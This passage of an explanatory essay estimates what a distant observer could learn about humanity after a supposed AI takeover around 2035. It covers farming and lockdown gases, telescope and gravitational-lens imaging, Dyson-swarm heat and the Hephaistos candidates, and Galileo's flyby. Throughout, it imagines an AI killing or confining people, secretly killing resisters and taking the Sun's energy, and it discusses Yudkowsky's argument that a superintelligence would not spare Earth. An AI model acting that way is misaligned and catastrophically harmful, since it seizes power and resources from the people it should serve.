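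If everyone died, far more land would grow wild. If all of the world's roughly 1.6 billion hectares of cropland took up carbon at the rate Koch and colleagues estimate for the Americas, carbon dioxide would fall by about 100 parts per million from today's 420. The real fall would be smaller, since much cropland would become grassland and the oceans would release some carbon. It would also take many decades and happen only if the AI stopped burning fossil fuels and left the land alone.

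### The lockdowns of 2020

The COVID-19 lockdowns caused a much faster change with far fewer deaths. In *Global tropospheric ozone responses to reduced NOx emissions*, Miyazaki, Bowman and colleagues (2021) fed satellite measurements into a model of atmospheric chemistry and compared 2020 emissions with the pattern of the previous ten years. Human emissions of nitrogen oxides were about 15% below normal worldwide in April and May, and 18 to 25% below in the worst-affected regions. The global fall in April was as high as 30% in an estimate based on records of human activity.

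Bauwens, Compernolle and colleagues found in *Impact of Coronavirus Outbreak on NO2 Pollution* (2020) that the drop in nitrogen dioxide over cities was larger, averaging 40% in China. *Nitrogen dioxide decline and rebound observed by GOME-2 and TROPOMI* shows that China returned to normal levels after about two months. *Global fine-scale changes in ambient NO2 during COVID-19 lockdowns*, which weights each place by its population, reports a worldwide fall of 16% in April.

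A distant telescope sees the whole planet at once, including natural sources, which produce about a quarter of all nitrogen oxides. Total emissions therefore fell by only about 11%. Kopparapu and colleagues' 15-metre telescope, 33 light-years away, needed 400 hours just to detect the gas at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. To detect an 11% change in it with the same confidence, the observer would need a ratio of about 44. The ratio grows with the square root of the observing time, so this would take

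$$400 \times \left(\frac{44}{5}\right)^2 \approx 31{,}000\ \text{hours},$$

or about three and a half years, by which time the lockdowns would be long over. A mirror about 100 metres across could do it in a month. From 1,300 light-years away, the mirror would have to be about 4 km across.

These figures assume clear skies and an observer who already knows the normal level exactly. Miyazaki and colleagues note that nitrogen dioxide falls from winter to summer even when emissions don't change. The seasonal changes in Earth's two hemispheres would partly cancel in a distant view, but the observer would still need several years of earlier measurements to recognise the dip as unusual. It would then know that people had burned less fuel for a few months. A deep recession or a fuel shortage could look the same.

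Changes in the atmosphere are a poor measure of how many people have died. The epidemics after 1492 killed about a tenth of humanity but may have changed carbon dioxide levels by only about 1%. By the middle of 2020, COVID-19 had killed roughly one person in 10,000, yet total nitrogen oxide emissions had fallen by 11%. Between 1980 and 2019, American nitrogen dioxide levels fell by about two thirds while the country's population grew by 100 million.

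### The gases of a fed population

Farming is more closely tied to the number of living people than engine use is. An AI that replaced humans would still need energy and metal, but it would have no use for wheat. Large-scale fertilizer use therefore probably means that a planet has living inhabitants who need food.

Modern farming depends on fertilizer that factories make by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen. Some of this nitrogen escapes from soil and manure as ammonia, and microbes turn some into nitrous oxide. Cattle and rice fields add methane. Haqq-Misra and colleagues attribute 81% of ammonia emissions and 40 to 50% of nitrous oxide emissions to human activity, mostly farming. They propose treating the three gases together as a sign of agriculture on a planet that also has oxygen, water vapour and carbon dioxide.

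Nitrous oxide and ammonia together are better evidence of farming than either alone, because each gas has other sources. *Evaluating the Plausible Range of N2O Biosignatures on Exo-Earths* (2022) finds that ocean microbes on a planet without farms could produce about as much nitrous oxide as intensive agriculture does. Ammonia is harder to attribute to other sources, because it disappears so quickly from air containing oxygen that something must be constantly replacing it.

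The gases would fade at very different rates if farming and other human sources stopped at once. The table uses levels from Haqq-Misra and colleagues, in parts per billion, and a ten-year lifetime for methane.

| Gas | Before farming | Today | Lifetime | Excess left after 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | 2 | 10 | Hours to days | None | None | None |
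| Methane | 570 | 1,900 | About 10 years | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Nitrous oxide | 170 | 335 | About 120 years | 99% | 92% | 43% |

An observer who found high methane and nitrous oxide but little ammonia could conclude that farming had stopped within the past decade or two. If only nitrous oxide was high, farming might have ended a century ago, or there might never have been any. In practice the ammonia would take a little longer to disappear, because fertilizer would remain in the soil and abandoned animals would live for a while.

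Ammonia and methane levels could give a rough estimate of the human population. If half of humanity died and all human sources of these gases halved, ammonia would soon drop from 10 to 6 parts per billion, while methane would take a decade or more to approach 1,235 parts per billion. But the same fall could happen if people ate less meat.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues find that today's levels of these gases are hard to distinguish from those before farming. The signal would be much clearer with 30 to 100 billion people, if each caused the same emissions as a person today. The figure of 10 parts per billion for ammonia is typical only of intensively farmed regions.

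### Machines without people, people without machines

In the scenarios Stevens and colleagues describe, industry stops when a civilization ends. An AI takeover might leave it running. Power plants could keep producing nitrogen dioxide and transmitters could keep leaking radio, and both signals might grow as the AI expanded. An observer watching for industry to collapse would see nothing wrong. Radio silence and clean air wouldn't show whether humanity was still alive either.

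Observers could just as easily mistake a living humanity for an extinct one, because a planet with clean air can be full of people, as in the Deus Ex Machina future. Checking for gases from farming wouldn't reliably prevent this mistake. In two of Haqq-Misra and colleagues' other futures, people live alongside very heavy industry while ammonia, methane and nitrous oxide are at or below their pre-farming levels.

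The most suspicious pattern would probably be a collapse in farming gases while industrial gases continued as before. Earth would look like this if an AI killed everyone and kept the power plants, or if people kept their power plants and began growing all their food in sealed tanks. A massacre could end most ammonia emissions within a season, whereas a change in how billions of people eat would probably take decades. To distinguish the two by the speed of the collapse, an observer would have to measure ammonia several times a year, and to have started before 2035.

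## Taking pictures of the surface

Gases from farming can at best suggest that someone on Earth is still producing food. A picture of people in a street would be much better evidence, and it might also show something about how they live. But from another star, Earth is a single dot of light. Even an observer only ten light-years away would need a telescope wider than the Sun to see people on it.

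### Detail and light

Two separate limits apply to any picture. The first is fine detail. Light is a wave, so a telescope blurs together any two points that are too close in the sky. Two linked telescopes with a baseline $B$ can separate points about $\lambda/B$ apart, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light and the angle is in radians. Something of width $l$ at a distance $d$ covers an angle of $l/d$, so to make it out an observer needs a baseline of

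$$B = \frac{\lambda d}{l}.$$

The second limit is the number of photons, or particles of light, that a telescope collects. A finer picture divides the same light among more dots. If a 2-metre telescope collects enough light to study a planet as a single dot, a picture 10 dots wide and 10 high would take the collecting area of a 20-metre telescope (Schneider, Léger and colleagues, 2009, *The Far Future of Exoplanet Direct Characterisation*).

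Photons also arrive at random, so a count of $N$ typically varies by about $\sqrt{N}$. With 100 photons per dot, the variation is 10%, and an object 10% brighter than the ground around it would be lost in the noise. With 10,000 photons, the variation is 1%, and the same object would stand out.

Moving two telescopes farther apart lets them resolve finer detail, but they collect no more light. A single pair measures the scene's structure at only one spacing and in one direction, so a full picture takes many pairs at different separations and angles.

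### A building 3,000 light-years away

Osmanov works through both limits for a Type II civilization. It could presumably place telescopes throughout its own planetary system, so the calculation assumes a baseline of 10 times the Earth-Sun distance. In green light, with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, that is enough to make out a 10-metre object from

$$d = \frac{Bl}{\lambda} = \frac{1.5\times10^{12} \times 10}{5.5\times10^{-7}} \approx 2.7\times10^{19}\ \text{metres},$$

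or about 3,000 light-years.

Collecting enough light is a bigger problem. About 500 watts of visible sunlight fall on each square metre of ground that faces the Sun. If a square 10 metres on a side reflects half of it, it sends out 25,000 watts, or about $7\times10^{22}$ photons a second. By the time these have spread over a hemisphere 3,000 light-years in radius, a square metre of collector catches one every 2.3 billion years. Osmanov wants a million photons in an hour, which takes a collecting area of $2\times10^{19}$ square metres. A round dish of that area would be about 5 million km across, nearly four times as wide as the Sun.

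Osmanov's published figure for the size of the collector is 3 million km. The derivation contains two small errors that partly cancel, and it treats the collector as a square. Correcting the derivation does not change the conclusion that only a Type II civilization could build such a collector.

At this resolution, a 10-metre building fills one dot, and an observer couldn't tell from that dot alone that somebody built it. The Great Pyramid, about 230 metres wide, would be 23 dots across and much easier to recognise. The observer would also have to combine light from telescopes more than a billion kilometres apart. Radio astronomers record the waves at each telescope and combine the recordings later, but no human device can record a wave that oscillates as fast as visible light. Osmanov suggests that an advanced civilization could do this with quantum computers made from artificial black holes,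 which is far more speculative than the rest of the calculation.

### A person ten light-years away

Buildings can outlast the people who lived in them, so the reputation argument needs pictures of the people themselves. Take a person half a metre across and an observer ten light-years away, about as close as an alien outpost could plausibly be. The baseline is

$$B = \frac{5.5\times10^{-7} \times 9.5\times10^{16}}{0.5} \approx 1.0\times10^{11}\ \text{metres},$$

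or 0.7 times the Earth-Sun distance.

The person has an area of about a quarter of a square metre, seen from above. At half reflection, that sends out 62 watts of visible light, or $1.7\times10^{20}$ photons a second. Spread over a hemisphere ten light-years in radius, this comes to $3\times10^{-15}$ photons per square metre per second, or one photon on each square metre every ten million years. To collect 10,000 photons in one second, the observer needs

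$$\frac{10^4}{3.1\times10^{-15}} \approx 3.2\times10^{18}\ \text{square metres},$$

which is a dish about 2 million km across. Even then the person is one dot. To see detail of 5 cm, enough to distinguish arms and legs, both the baseline and the dish would have to be ten times as wide.

The table applies the same steps to other things an observer ten light-years away might want to make out. Each row allows 10,000 photons per dot and assumes perfect optics with no stray light, so a real telescope would have to be larger.

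| Subject | Detail | Exposure | Baseline | Width of collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 1,000 km | 1 hour | 52 km | 17 m |
| Large field | 100 m | 1 hour | 520,000 km | 170 km |
| House | 10 m | 1 hour | 5.2 million km | 1,700 km |
| Person lying still | 0.5 m | 1 hour | 100 million km | 34,000 km |
| Person who may move | 0.5 m | 1 second | 100 million km | 2 million km |

Osmanov estimates that a Type I civilization, which uses as much power as its planet receives from its star, could not build anything much larger than Earth in a thousand years. Such a civilization might be able to photograph houses from ten light-years away, but not people. At 1,300 light-years, even a Type II civilization would have difficulty photographing people. A one-second exposure would require a dish about 260 million km across, nearly as wide as Earth's orbit, and a baseline of 90 Earth-Sun distances.

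### What longer exposures lose

Lengthening the exposure from a second to an hour reduces the collector width given in the table by a factor of 60, but this only works for people who keep still for the whole hour, such as those asleep or sunbathing. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses their own width in about a third of a second, so even a one-second exposure blurs them across several dots. In an hour they could walk 5 km and spread their light over 10,000 dots, adding almost nothing to any of them.

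Schneider and colleagues raise the same problem for alien animals. A creature 10 metres long moving at only one centimetre per second travels its own length in about 17 minutes. Their published telescope sizes don't follow from the formulas above, but the point about movement doesn't depend on those sizes.

Earth's rotation is faster but easier to handle. Ground at the equator moves half a metre in about a thousandth of a second. Because the motion is steady, the observer can shift each instant's data to compensate, but doing this over an hour requires knowing the motion to about one part in three million. Rotation also carries every city into darkness. The observer could switch to the heat that people give off, at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, but half-metre detail would then require a baseline of about 13 Earth-Sun distances.

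Roofs and thick clouds block the view in both kinds of light. An observer can wait for a gap in the clouds, but people who stay indoors never appear, however good the telescope is.

Schneider (2010), in *Reply to 'A Comment on "The Far Future of Exoplanet Direct Characterization"'*, expects it to be several centuries before human astronomers can see the shape of metre-sized organisms on other planets. Schneider thinks it might be quicker to find pictures of aliens in their own radio signals.

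### What telescopes could do without a star's help

Turyshev (2025), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets*, considers a much easier target, a 10-by-10-pixel picture of an Earth-sized planet 33 light-years away, with each pixel about 1,300 km across. This takes either a single mirror 162 km across or linked telescopes 133 km apart. Conventional methods still fall short of the required detail and light by a factor of 100 to 100,000.

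The resolution of a 15-metre space telescope, for example, would be about 10,000 times too coarse. Even if the resolution were fine enough, the telescope would take around 19 years to collect enough light for each pixel. A telescope that cannot resolve the planet can still measure how its brightness changes as continents turn in and out of view. Turyshev calculates that these measurements could produce a rough map in about ten days, but it would show only differences in longitude.

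The most promising design is an array of a thousand one-metre mirrors spread over about 100 km. It could finish the picture in about a week under ideal conditions, or in two to nine weeks with realistic losses. But the thousand spacecraft would have to keep the lengths of their light paths steady to within five nanometres, which Turyshev doesn't expect humans to manage before 2045. The array looks achievable for a civilization somewhat more advanced than ours, so an observer with a coarse map of Earth is much more plausible than one with pictures of people.

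### Using a star as a lens

The Sun's gravity bends light that passes close to its edge, an effect called the solar gravitational lens. Rays from a distant planet that pass the Sun on all sides begin to meet about 550 Earth-Sun distances away on the far side. A telescope there would show the planet's light as a thin ring around the Sun, brightened up to 100 billion times. An observer in another system would use its own star. The distance at which the rays begin to meet is proportional to the square of the star's radius divided by its mass, so for a star with a fifth of the Sun's radius and mass it would be only about 110 Earth-Sun distances.

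The telescope must be on the line that runs from Earth through the star, so an observer must choose Earth as a target before launching it. Turyshev thinks a human spacecraft with a solar sail could reach the right distance in about 25 years.

*Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens* (Turyshev, 2026) tests how much of the Apollo 17 photograph of Earth would survive the process if the planet were 98 light-years from a one-metre telescope. At the telescope's position, the lens projects the planet's light into a cylinder 1.3 km wide. The spacecraft measures the ring's brightness at 128 × 128 points in that cylinder, about 10 metres apart. Each reading mixes light from one patch of the surface with blurred light from the rest of the planet, and a computer has to undo the mixing.

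The Sun's outer atmosphere, the corona, is 77,000 times as bright as the planet's ring. The computer can subtract the corona's average light but not its random fluctuation. With 80,100 photons a second from the planet, 6.2 billion from the corona and 30 minutes at each point, the signal-to-noise ratio of the readings is

$$\frac{80{,}100 \times 1{,}800}{\sqrt{6.2\times10^{9} \times 1{,}800}} \approx 43.$$

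Undoing the mixing amplifies the noise, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of the finished picture to about 7. Each pixel covers 100 km, but the smallest recoverable detail is 200 to 230 km across. One spacecraft would need 341 days of exposure.

This result depends on demanding conditions. An error of ten parts per million in measuring the corona would create false features about three quarters as bright as the planet. The equator moves 836 km in 30 minutes, so observers have to take one-minute exposures and line them up afterwards. The test also assumes the instrument has already separated the ring from the Sun's glare, which is hard because a one-metre telescope can't properly distinguish the ring from the Sun's edge.

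Clouds cause the worst failure. When the computer treated readings of a turning planet with moving clouds as a still picture, the finest detail it recovered was about 4,200 km across. Combining 16 visits to the same face of the planet restored the fine detail, at least with the artificial clouds in the test. But that assumes the full exposure at every point on each visit, so a single spacecraft would take about 15 years. The method keeps what stays the same and discards what changes, so it would remove every person, car and ship along with the clouds.

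Finer pictures quickly become impractical. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate the observing time for an Earth-sized planet 33 light-years away, again with a one-metre telescope.

| Picture | Width of each dot | Observing time |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 100 km | 3 days |
| 256 × 256 | 50 km | Half a year |
| 512 × 512 | 25 km | 33 years |

Doubling the detail of a picture multiplies the observing time by 64. The picture has four times as many points, and each point takes 16 times as long to average out the noise, because undoing the mixing amplifies the noise four times as much. The time also rises with about the fourth power of distance. From 1,300 light-years away, the coarsest of these pictures would take one telescope nearly 20,000 years. A Type II civilization could send 20,000 telescopes and finish it in about a year.

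More telescopes wouldn't be enough to photograph people, however. At a wavelength of one micrometre, the finest angle Turyshev gives for the lens corresponds to about 46 metres at a distance of ten light-years, nearly 100 times the width of a person. To see people, an observer has to build the enormous dish instead.

### What a coarse map would show

A map with pixels 100 or 200 km wide would show Earth's oceans, deserts and ice. A colour map could also show vegetation, because plants reflect much more light at wavelengths just beyond visible red. Vidal and colleagues suggest that a lens picture with pixels 224 km wide could reveal vast fields of solar panels, continent-scale farming or a planet-wide city.

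Few of the ten futures that Haqq-Misra and colleagues describe change Earth that much. In Big Brother is Watching, cities cover most of the land. In Transhumanism and Sword of Damocles, engineered material covers 80 to 90% of the planet. All three would stand out on a coarse map. But Golden Age alters only about 1% of Earth's surface and Ouroboros about 3%, in patches too scattered for even a 1,024 × 1,024 picture to resolve, so the lens wouldn't help an observer tell those two apart.

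In Deus Ex Machina, lens pictures would show the AI civilization's networks covering Mars and filling the atmosphere of Venus, but no large artificial features on Earth. The observer still wouldn't know whether anyone lived there.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues think an observer would need a resolution of about 50 metres to recognise cities and farmland of ordinary size, and they expect it to come from a probe rather than a lens. Images that sharp would show whether roads were still maintained and fields still planted. Such upkeep would be good evidence of survivors, unless machines were doing the work.

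### What a perfect picture would settle

Suppose an observer has solved all these problems and can watch every outdoor place on Earth, day and night, at one-centimetre resolution. From ten light-years away, with one-second exposures, that would take a dish about 100 million km across.

The observer would see people walking, working and playing, and could conclude that humans were alive when the light left, unless someone had staged the scene. It could also estimate how many there were, even though most people would be indoors at any moment. If an AI took over in 2035, earlier pictures would show how many people normally appear outside for each house, car or field, and the observer could apply the same ratios to later pictures. This would probably distinguish eight billion people from four billion, as long as people went outside about as often as before, which they did not during the lockdowns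 of 2020. If an AI kept a million people in a sealed shelter, the observer would count none of them.

A perfect picture could prove some kinds of mistreatment beyond reasonable doubt. The observer could learn a lot about how freely people move by following them from door to door and seeing whether they travel between cities, take different routes and come home at different times, or whether thousands of them walk between the same two buildings every day behind a fence. It could also see starving people, mass graves and people shot while trying to leave.

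Proving good treatment is much harder, because people can behave in the same way for very different reasons. A school playground and a prison yard both have a fence, fixed hours and a few adults on watch. People may stay in one town all their lives because they like it or because an AI punishes anyone who leaves. If the number of children fell by half, parents might have chosen smaller families, or the AI might have sterilised them. Even people who travel freely might live under an AI that reads every message and quietly kills the few who plan to resist it. Those deaths would be hard to pick out among the tens of millions that occur in an ordinary year.

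Closer views of faces wouldn't show whether people were content. Someone under threat can smile, and an AI could keep a population cheerful with drugs. Pictures also wouldn't show who was in charge. The observer might see a machine close a city's gates, but it couldn't tell whether the AI had decided to close them or the residents had voted to. It would need to know what people were saying to one another, and most conversations take place indoors or over cables, where telescopes can't observe them.

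## Looking for structures around the Sun

A superintelligence that wants resources will probably want energy, and the Sun is by far the largest source within reach. If the AI collected a noticeable share of the Sun's light, its equipment would be much easier to find than anything people do on Earth. This equipment would be called a Dyson swarm, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested in 1960 that astronomers look for such structures around other stars. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, explains that Dyson had in mind many separate objects on their own orbits, rather than a solid shell, which would drift off centre and buckle.

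### Why a swarm glows

A computer running on sunlight turns practically all its electricity into heat, and a swarm of such machines has to radiate that heat into space or it will keep getting hotter. According to *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), this is true however efficient the machines are, unless they are built to send out a coherent beam such as a laser.

An AI could make the heat harder to find by radiating it at a very low temperature, but it would gain little energy. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) compares radiators at 290 K, about the temperature of a cool room, with radiators at 29 K. The colder ones raise the share of sunlight that can do useful work from 95% to 99.5%, but they need 10,000 times the area.

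Heat near room temperature is infrared light with a wavelength of around 10 micrometres, where the Sun is fairly faint. Suppose a swarm at 300 K absorbs a fraction $f$ of the Sun's light. The visible Sun dims to $1-f$ of its normal brightness. At 12 micrometres, a 300 K object gives off about 600 times as much of its power as the Sun does, so the brightness of the whole system, compared with the Sun today, is roughly

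$$(1-f) + 600f.$$

A swarm that absorbs 1% of the sunlight therefore dims the visible Sun by 1% but makes the system seven times as bright at 12 micrometres. The last column of the table compares the swarm's heat with Earth's, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

| Share of sunlight used | Brightness at 12 micrometres (today = 1) | Waste heat (watts) | Compared with Earth's heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.06 | 3.8 × 10²² | 310,000 times |
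| 0.1% | 1.6 | 3.8 × 10²³ | 3.1 million times |
| 1% | 7 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 31 million times |
| 10% | 61 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 310 million times |
| 90% | 540 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 billion times |

A civilization with technology like ours could find this heat. NASA's WISE satellite, which mapped the whole sky with a 40-centimetre telescope, could detect sources as faint as about a thousandth of a jansky at 12 micrometres. At that sensitivity, it could detect the 1% swarm's heat from roughly 3,000 light-years away.

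### Seven candidates and the galaxies behind them

Detecting the heat is easier than showing that it comes from a swarm. *Project Hephaistos I* (Suazo et al., 2022) used WISE and the European satellite Gaia to set limits on how common swarms are. Among 270,000 stars within about 330 light-years, fewer than one in 50,000 could have a 300 K swarm that absorbs 90% of the star's light. Out to 16,000 light-years, the limit weakens to about one in 1,250 because WISE can't detect faint sources that far away. The limits are also weaker for less complete swarms, which are easier to confuse with natural sources of infrared.

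Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) later searched for individual candidates in *Project Hephaistos*. They started with about 5 million stars within 980 light-years and kept the 320,000 or so that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres. They compared each star with models of swarms that absorb at least 10% of the starlight, and about 11,000 fitted. After they removed stars in dusty clouds, probable young stars and weak detections, 368 were left. They inspected the images by eye and rejected 328 because another object's light was mixed in, and 33 for other reasons. The remaining seven, labelled A to G, are all red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars.

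Within weeks, Ren, Garrett and Siemion reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024). They proposed that the extra infrared came from distant galaxies that happen to lie almost directly behind the stars. Thick dust in these galaxies hides a bright centre and glows in the infrared. WISE blurs together anything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres, so it can't separate such a galaxy from the star.

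Ren, Garrett and Siemion argued that these galaxies are common enough to explain all seven candidates, but the density they give, 9 × 10⁻⁶ per square arcsecond, appears to have the wrong unit. It matches the published count only if it is per square arcminute. At that density, a search of 5 million stars should find a total of about 0.4 galaxies within 3.25 arcseconds of a star, not seven. Their explanation still works because the published count covers only brighter galaxies. Most of the candidates are about 2.5 times fainter at 12 micrometres, and galaxies that faint could plausibly be ten times as common.

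Follow-up observations have mostly supported the galaxy explanation. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) identified the source near G as an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star. In July 2026, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues reported in *Project Hephaistos* that the James Webb telescope had found galaxies about one arcsecond from D and E. The two stars themselves show no sign of extra infrared.

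Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found strong evidence of a background object for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and ambiguous evidence for F. They also rated the evidence for D as weak, so a star that looks clean in older images may still have a galaxy behind it. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found nothing unusual about any of the candidate stars apart from the infrared. The best-fitting swarm for F covers 17% of the star in their paper, compared with 3% in the 2024 paper, because a few brightness measurements constrain such a model only loosely.

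Unlike these searches, an observer who had studied the Sun since before the swarm existed could rule out a background galaxy, because a galaxy doesn't become seven times brighter over a few years. Dust is harder to rule out. A collision between planets can make enough of it to turn more than 1% of a star's light into infrared, and Suazo and colleagues note that their swarm model is identical to a model of a thin dust disc. But dust from a collision should appear quickly and then fade, whereas a swarm would keep growing. Dyson also wanted a second kind of evidence before calling such an object artificial, for example flickering as starlight shines through gaps, or stray radio noise from large electrical machinery.

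### What the heat says about the builder

A growing swarm would show that someone near the Sun had enormous power, and its brightness would show how much. Suppose that the AI starts in 2035 with humanity's present power use, about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and doubles it every year. Its power use reaches 0.01% of the Sun's output after 31 doublings, in 2066, when the system is 6% brighter at 12 micrometres. It reaches 1% in about 2073 and 100% by 2080. An observer that measured the infrared every year could see the yearly doubling and work backwards to 2035. The date would be uncertain, because the observer would have to assume that the early growth it couldn't see was equally fast. If the first 31 doublings took two years each, the true start would be 31 years earlier than the estimate.

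The waste heat would reveal very little about what the machines were doing or who built them. If the radiators were all at one temperature, their spectrum would be a smooth curve that depended only on that temperature and the total power, so it would look the same whether the machines were running hospitals or making paperclips. It also wouldn't show whether the builder was an AI or humans who had kept control of it, though a very fast start might suggest that machines did most of the work. The swarm might not even have a single owner, since *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014) suggests that one could grow without central planning as many separate groups each added collectors.

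### Whether Earth still gets sunlight

A large swarm may threaten human survival by taking the light that plants need. Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that leaving Earth its share would take about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. He compares asking for this share to asking a billionaire for $77, and argues that humans couldn't buy the sunlight either. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, but the stronger side may still profit more by taking what the weaker one has. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many were sent to the glue factory because their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

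Yudkowsky argues that companies would regard an AI that takes a few gigawatts and stops as a failure, and would build a more ambitious one. The first commenter on the post accepts that the size of the Solar System doesn't protect anyone by itself, but asks Yudkowsky to address AI researcher Paul Christiano's arguments that an AI might care about humans slightly. Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with this possibility. He claims that an AI won't give up resources for something it doesn't want, and a slight concern for humans, or for its reputation, would be a reason to want to spare them.

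Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the share of the Sun's light that lands on Earth, but a simple hole in the swarm would let out much more. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so a hole halfway between them would have to be about 700,000 km across for people on Earth to see the whole Sun. That is 5.5 millionths of the area of a sphere at that distance from the Sun, or 12,000 times Yudkowsky's share. The AI could recover most of the extra light by placing more collectors near Earth to catch what misses the planet.

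The AI would also have to deal with the swarm's heat. Suppose a nearly complete swarm inside Earth's orbit radiates evenly in all directions. Without a hole to let sunlight through, Earth would receive about as much power as it does now, but as infrared, so it would go dark without freezing. With a hole, Earth would receive both its normal sunlight and the swarm's heat. The temperature at which it balances incoming and outgoing radiation would rise by about 63°C, from 255 K to 318 K. To keep people alive outdoors, the AI would have to leave the hole and shield Earth from the heat. Neither is likely to take much of its resources, but an observer that found only the hole couldn't assume Earth was habitable.

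People could still be alive even if the structures had no hole to let sunlight reach Earth. Yudkowsky estimates that keeping today's population alive would take about 800 billion watts, at 100 watts per person. That is roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food under lamps would take far more power, but probably still a small fraction of Earth's sunlight, so the AI could close the hole and keep people alive indoors.

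### Looking for the gap

While the swarm uses only 1% of the sunlight, Earth stays sunlit whether or not the AI intends it, so a gap for Earth is evidence of intent only when the rest of the swarm is nearly complete. Suazo and colleagues fitted models that assume equal covering in every direction, so the fits couldn't distinguish a swarm with a gap for one planet from one without.

The James Webb telescope can't take a useful picture either. Zackrisson and colleagues calculate that a swarm around a red dwarf 650 light-years away would be more than ten times too small for it to resolve, and the hole would be hundreds of times smaller than the swarm. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres, an observer ten light-years away would need a baseline of about 1.3 km to resolve the 700,000 km hole. Even then, the hole might barely stand out, because the observer would see the warm far side of the swarm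 through it.

The gap's movement would help to identify it. Collectors halfway to the Sun orbit in about 129 days, but the gap has to keep pace with Earth and take a year, so each collector would have to turn edge-on or move aside when it reached the gap. An observer in the plane of Earth's orbit might see a yearly flash when the gap crosses in front of the Sun. The flash would last up to 39 hours and reveal about a quarter of the Sun's face at its peak. But if the AI had placed extra collectors near Earth to catch the stray light, they would block most of the flash.

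A better method is to look for Earth itself. If sunlight still reaches Earth, the planet reflects about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, mostly as visible and near-infrared light. The Sun normally outshines this by about ten billion to one, but a swarm that let out only 1% of the sunlight would reduce the ratio to a hundred million to one. A nearly complete swarm with a bright Earth beside it would be strong evidence that someone had chosen to leave the planet in sunlight, and the spectrum might show whether plants were still growing there. They could have done so to preserve the plants, or to keep a nature reserve with no people in it.

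### When the swarm hides Earth

A swarm makes Earth harder to study in the infrared long before the swarm is complete. An instrument like LIFE cancels the Sun's light by treating the Sun as a single point, so most of the heat from a swarm spread across Earth's orbit would get through.

Take the 1% swarm, which gives off 31 million times as much heat as Earth, and suppose that it looks like an evenly bright disc as wide as Earth's orbit. For Earth to be as bright as the part of the swarm around it, the observer has to isolate a patch with one 31-millionth of the disc's area. The patch would be

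$$\frac{300\ \text{million km}}{\sqrt{31\ \text{million}}} \approx 54{,}000\ \text{km}$$

across, or about four times as wide as Earth. From ten light-years away, at 10 micrometres, this takes a baseline of about 18 km. Without the swarm, a baseline of about 6 metres would be enough to separate Earth from the Sun. From 1,300 light-years away, the baseline has to grow from about 800 metres to 2,300 km.

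Earth would still be visible despite the swarm, but only with a much larger instrument. An observer without one would have to subtract the swarm's heat from the total, which would keep changing. If the swarm captured 1% of the sunlight and was doubling every year, its heat output would rise by the equivalent of Earth's entire heat output every second and a half. Real swarms would probably also be uneven, and a cluster containing one 31-millionth of the machines would look as bright as a planet. The observer could tell Earth from a cluster by the gases in Earth's air, but only after collecting enough light for a spectrum.

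Visible light has a similar problem. If the collectors in a 1% swarm reflected 1% of the light that hit them, they would send out more than 700,000 times as much reflected light as Earth does. However, if the AI kept the whole swarm well inside Mercury's orbit, an observer could block its light along with the Sun's and still study Earth.

If the AI started in 2035 and its waste heat doubled every year, that heat would equal Earth's natural heat by about 2048 and be 31 million times as great 25 years later. An observer that wants to find out what happened to the people by detecting gases in infrared should therefore collect as much light as it can from the first decade or so after the takeover. An observer that starts watching only when the swarm is bright enough to notice will have missed that light.

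## Sending a probe to look from close by

A probe near Earth could use a small camera to see things that a telescope light-years away could see only with a dish wider than the Sun. Humans have tested this once, in December 1990, when NASA's Galileo spacecraft flew past Earth to pick up speed on its way to Jupiter. The astronomer Carl Sagan persuaded NASA to point the spacecraft's instruments at the ground, and his team asked what the data could prove to someone who knew nothing else about Earth. According to Scientific American's *How Would We Know There’s Life on Earth?*, they treated life as the "hypothesis of last resort".

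### What Galileo found

Galileo came within 960 km of Earth's surface. Its infrared spectrometer found water vapour, polar ice and temperatures from about −30°C to 18°C, and sunlight glinted off the darkest areas as it would off liquid. *Earth as an Exoplanet* (Robinson and Reinhard, 2018) explains the Galileo team's evidence for life. Air can gain oxygen without life when sunlight splits water vapour and the hydrogen escapes into space, but that would have taken many billions of years to produce as much as Galileo measured. Methane was even harder to explain without life, because oxygen destroys it and no known geological source could replace it fast enough. The land also reflected much more light at wavelengths just beyond visible red, as plants do.

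The spectrometer also detected carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide, ozone and nitrous oxide, none of which was evidence of technology. Most of the methane came from human activity, but the team could infer only that living things were probably producing it.

Radio was the only strong sign of technology. Galileo picked up narrowband signals between 4 and 5 MHz, separate from one another in both frequency and time. More than a billion people were alive in 1850, but Dorrian (2023) points out in *Carl Sagan detected life on Earth 30 years ago* that the same flyby at any time before the 20th century would have found no definitive evidence of a civilization.

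The pictures showed no cities and no clear examples of farming. Dorrian explains that the flyby's path limited the most detailed images to central Australia's deserts and Antarctica's ice, and that the closest approach was on the day side, where city lights don't show. One frame covers the area near McMurdo Station, an American research base where hundreds of people work in summer, and NASA's caption for it describes an ice shelf and a few mountains.

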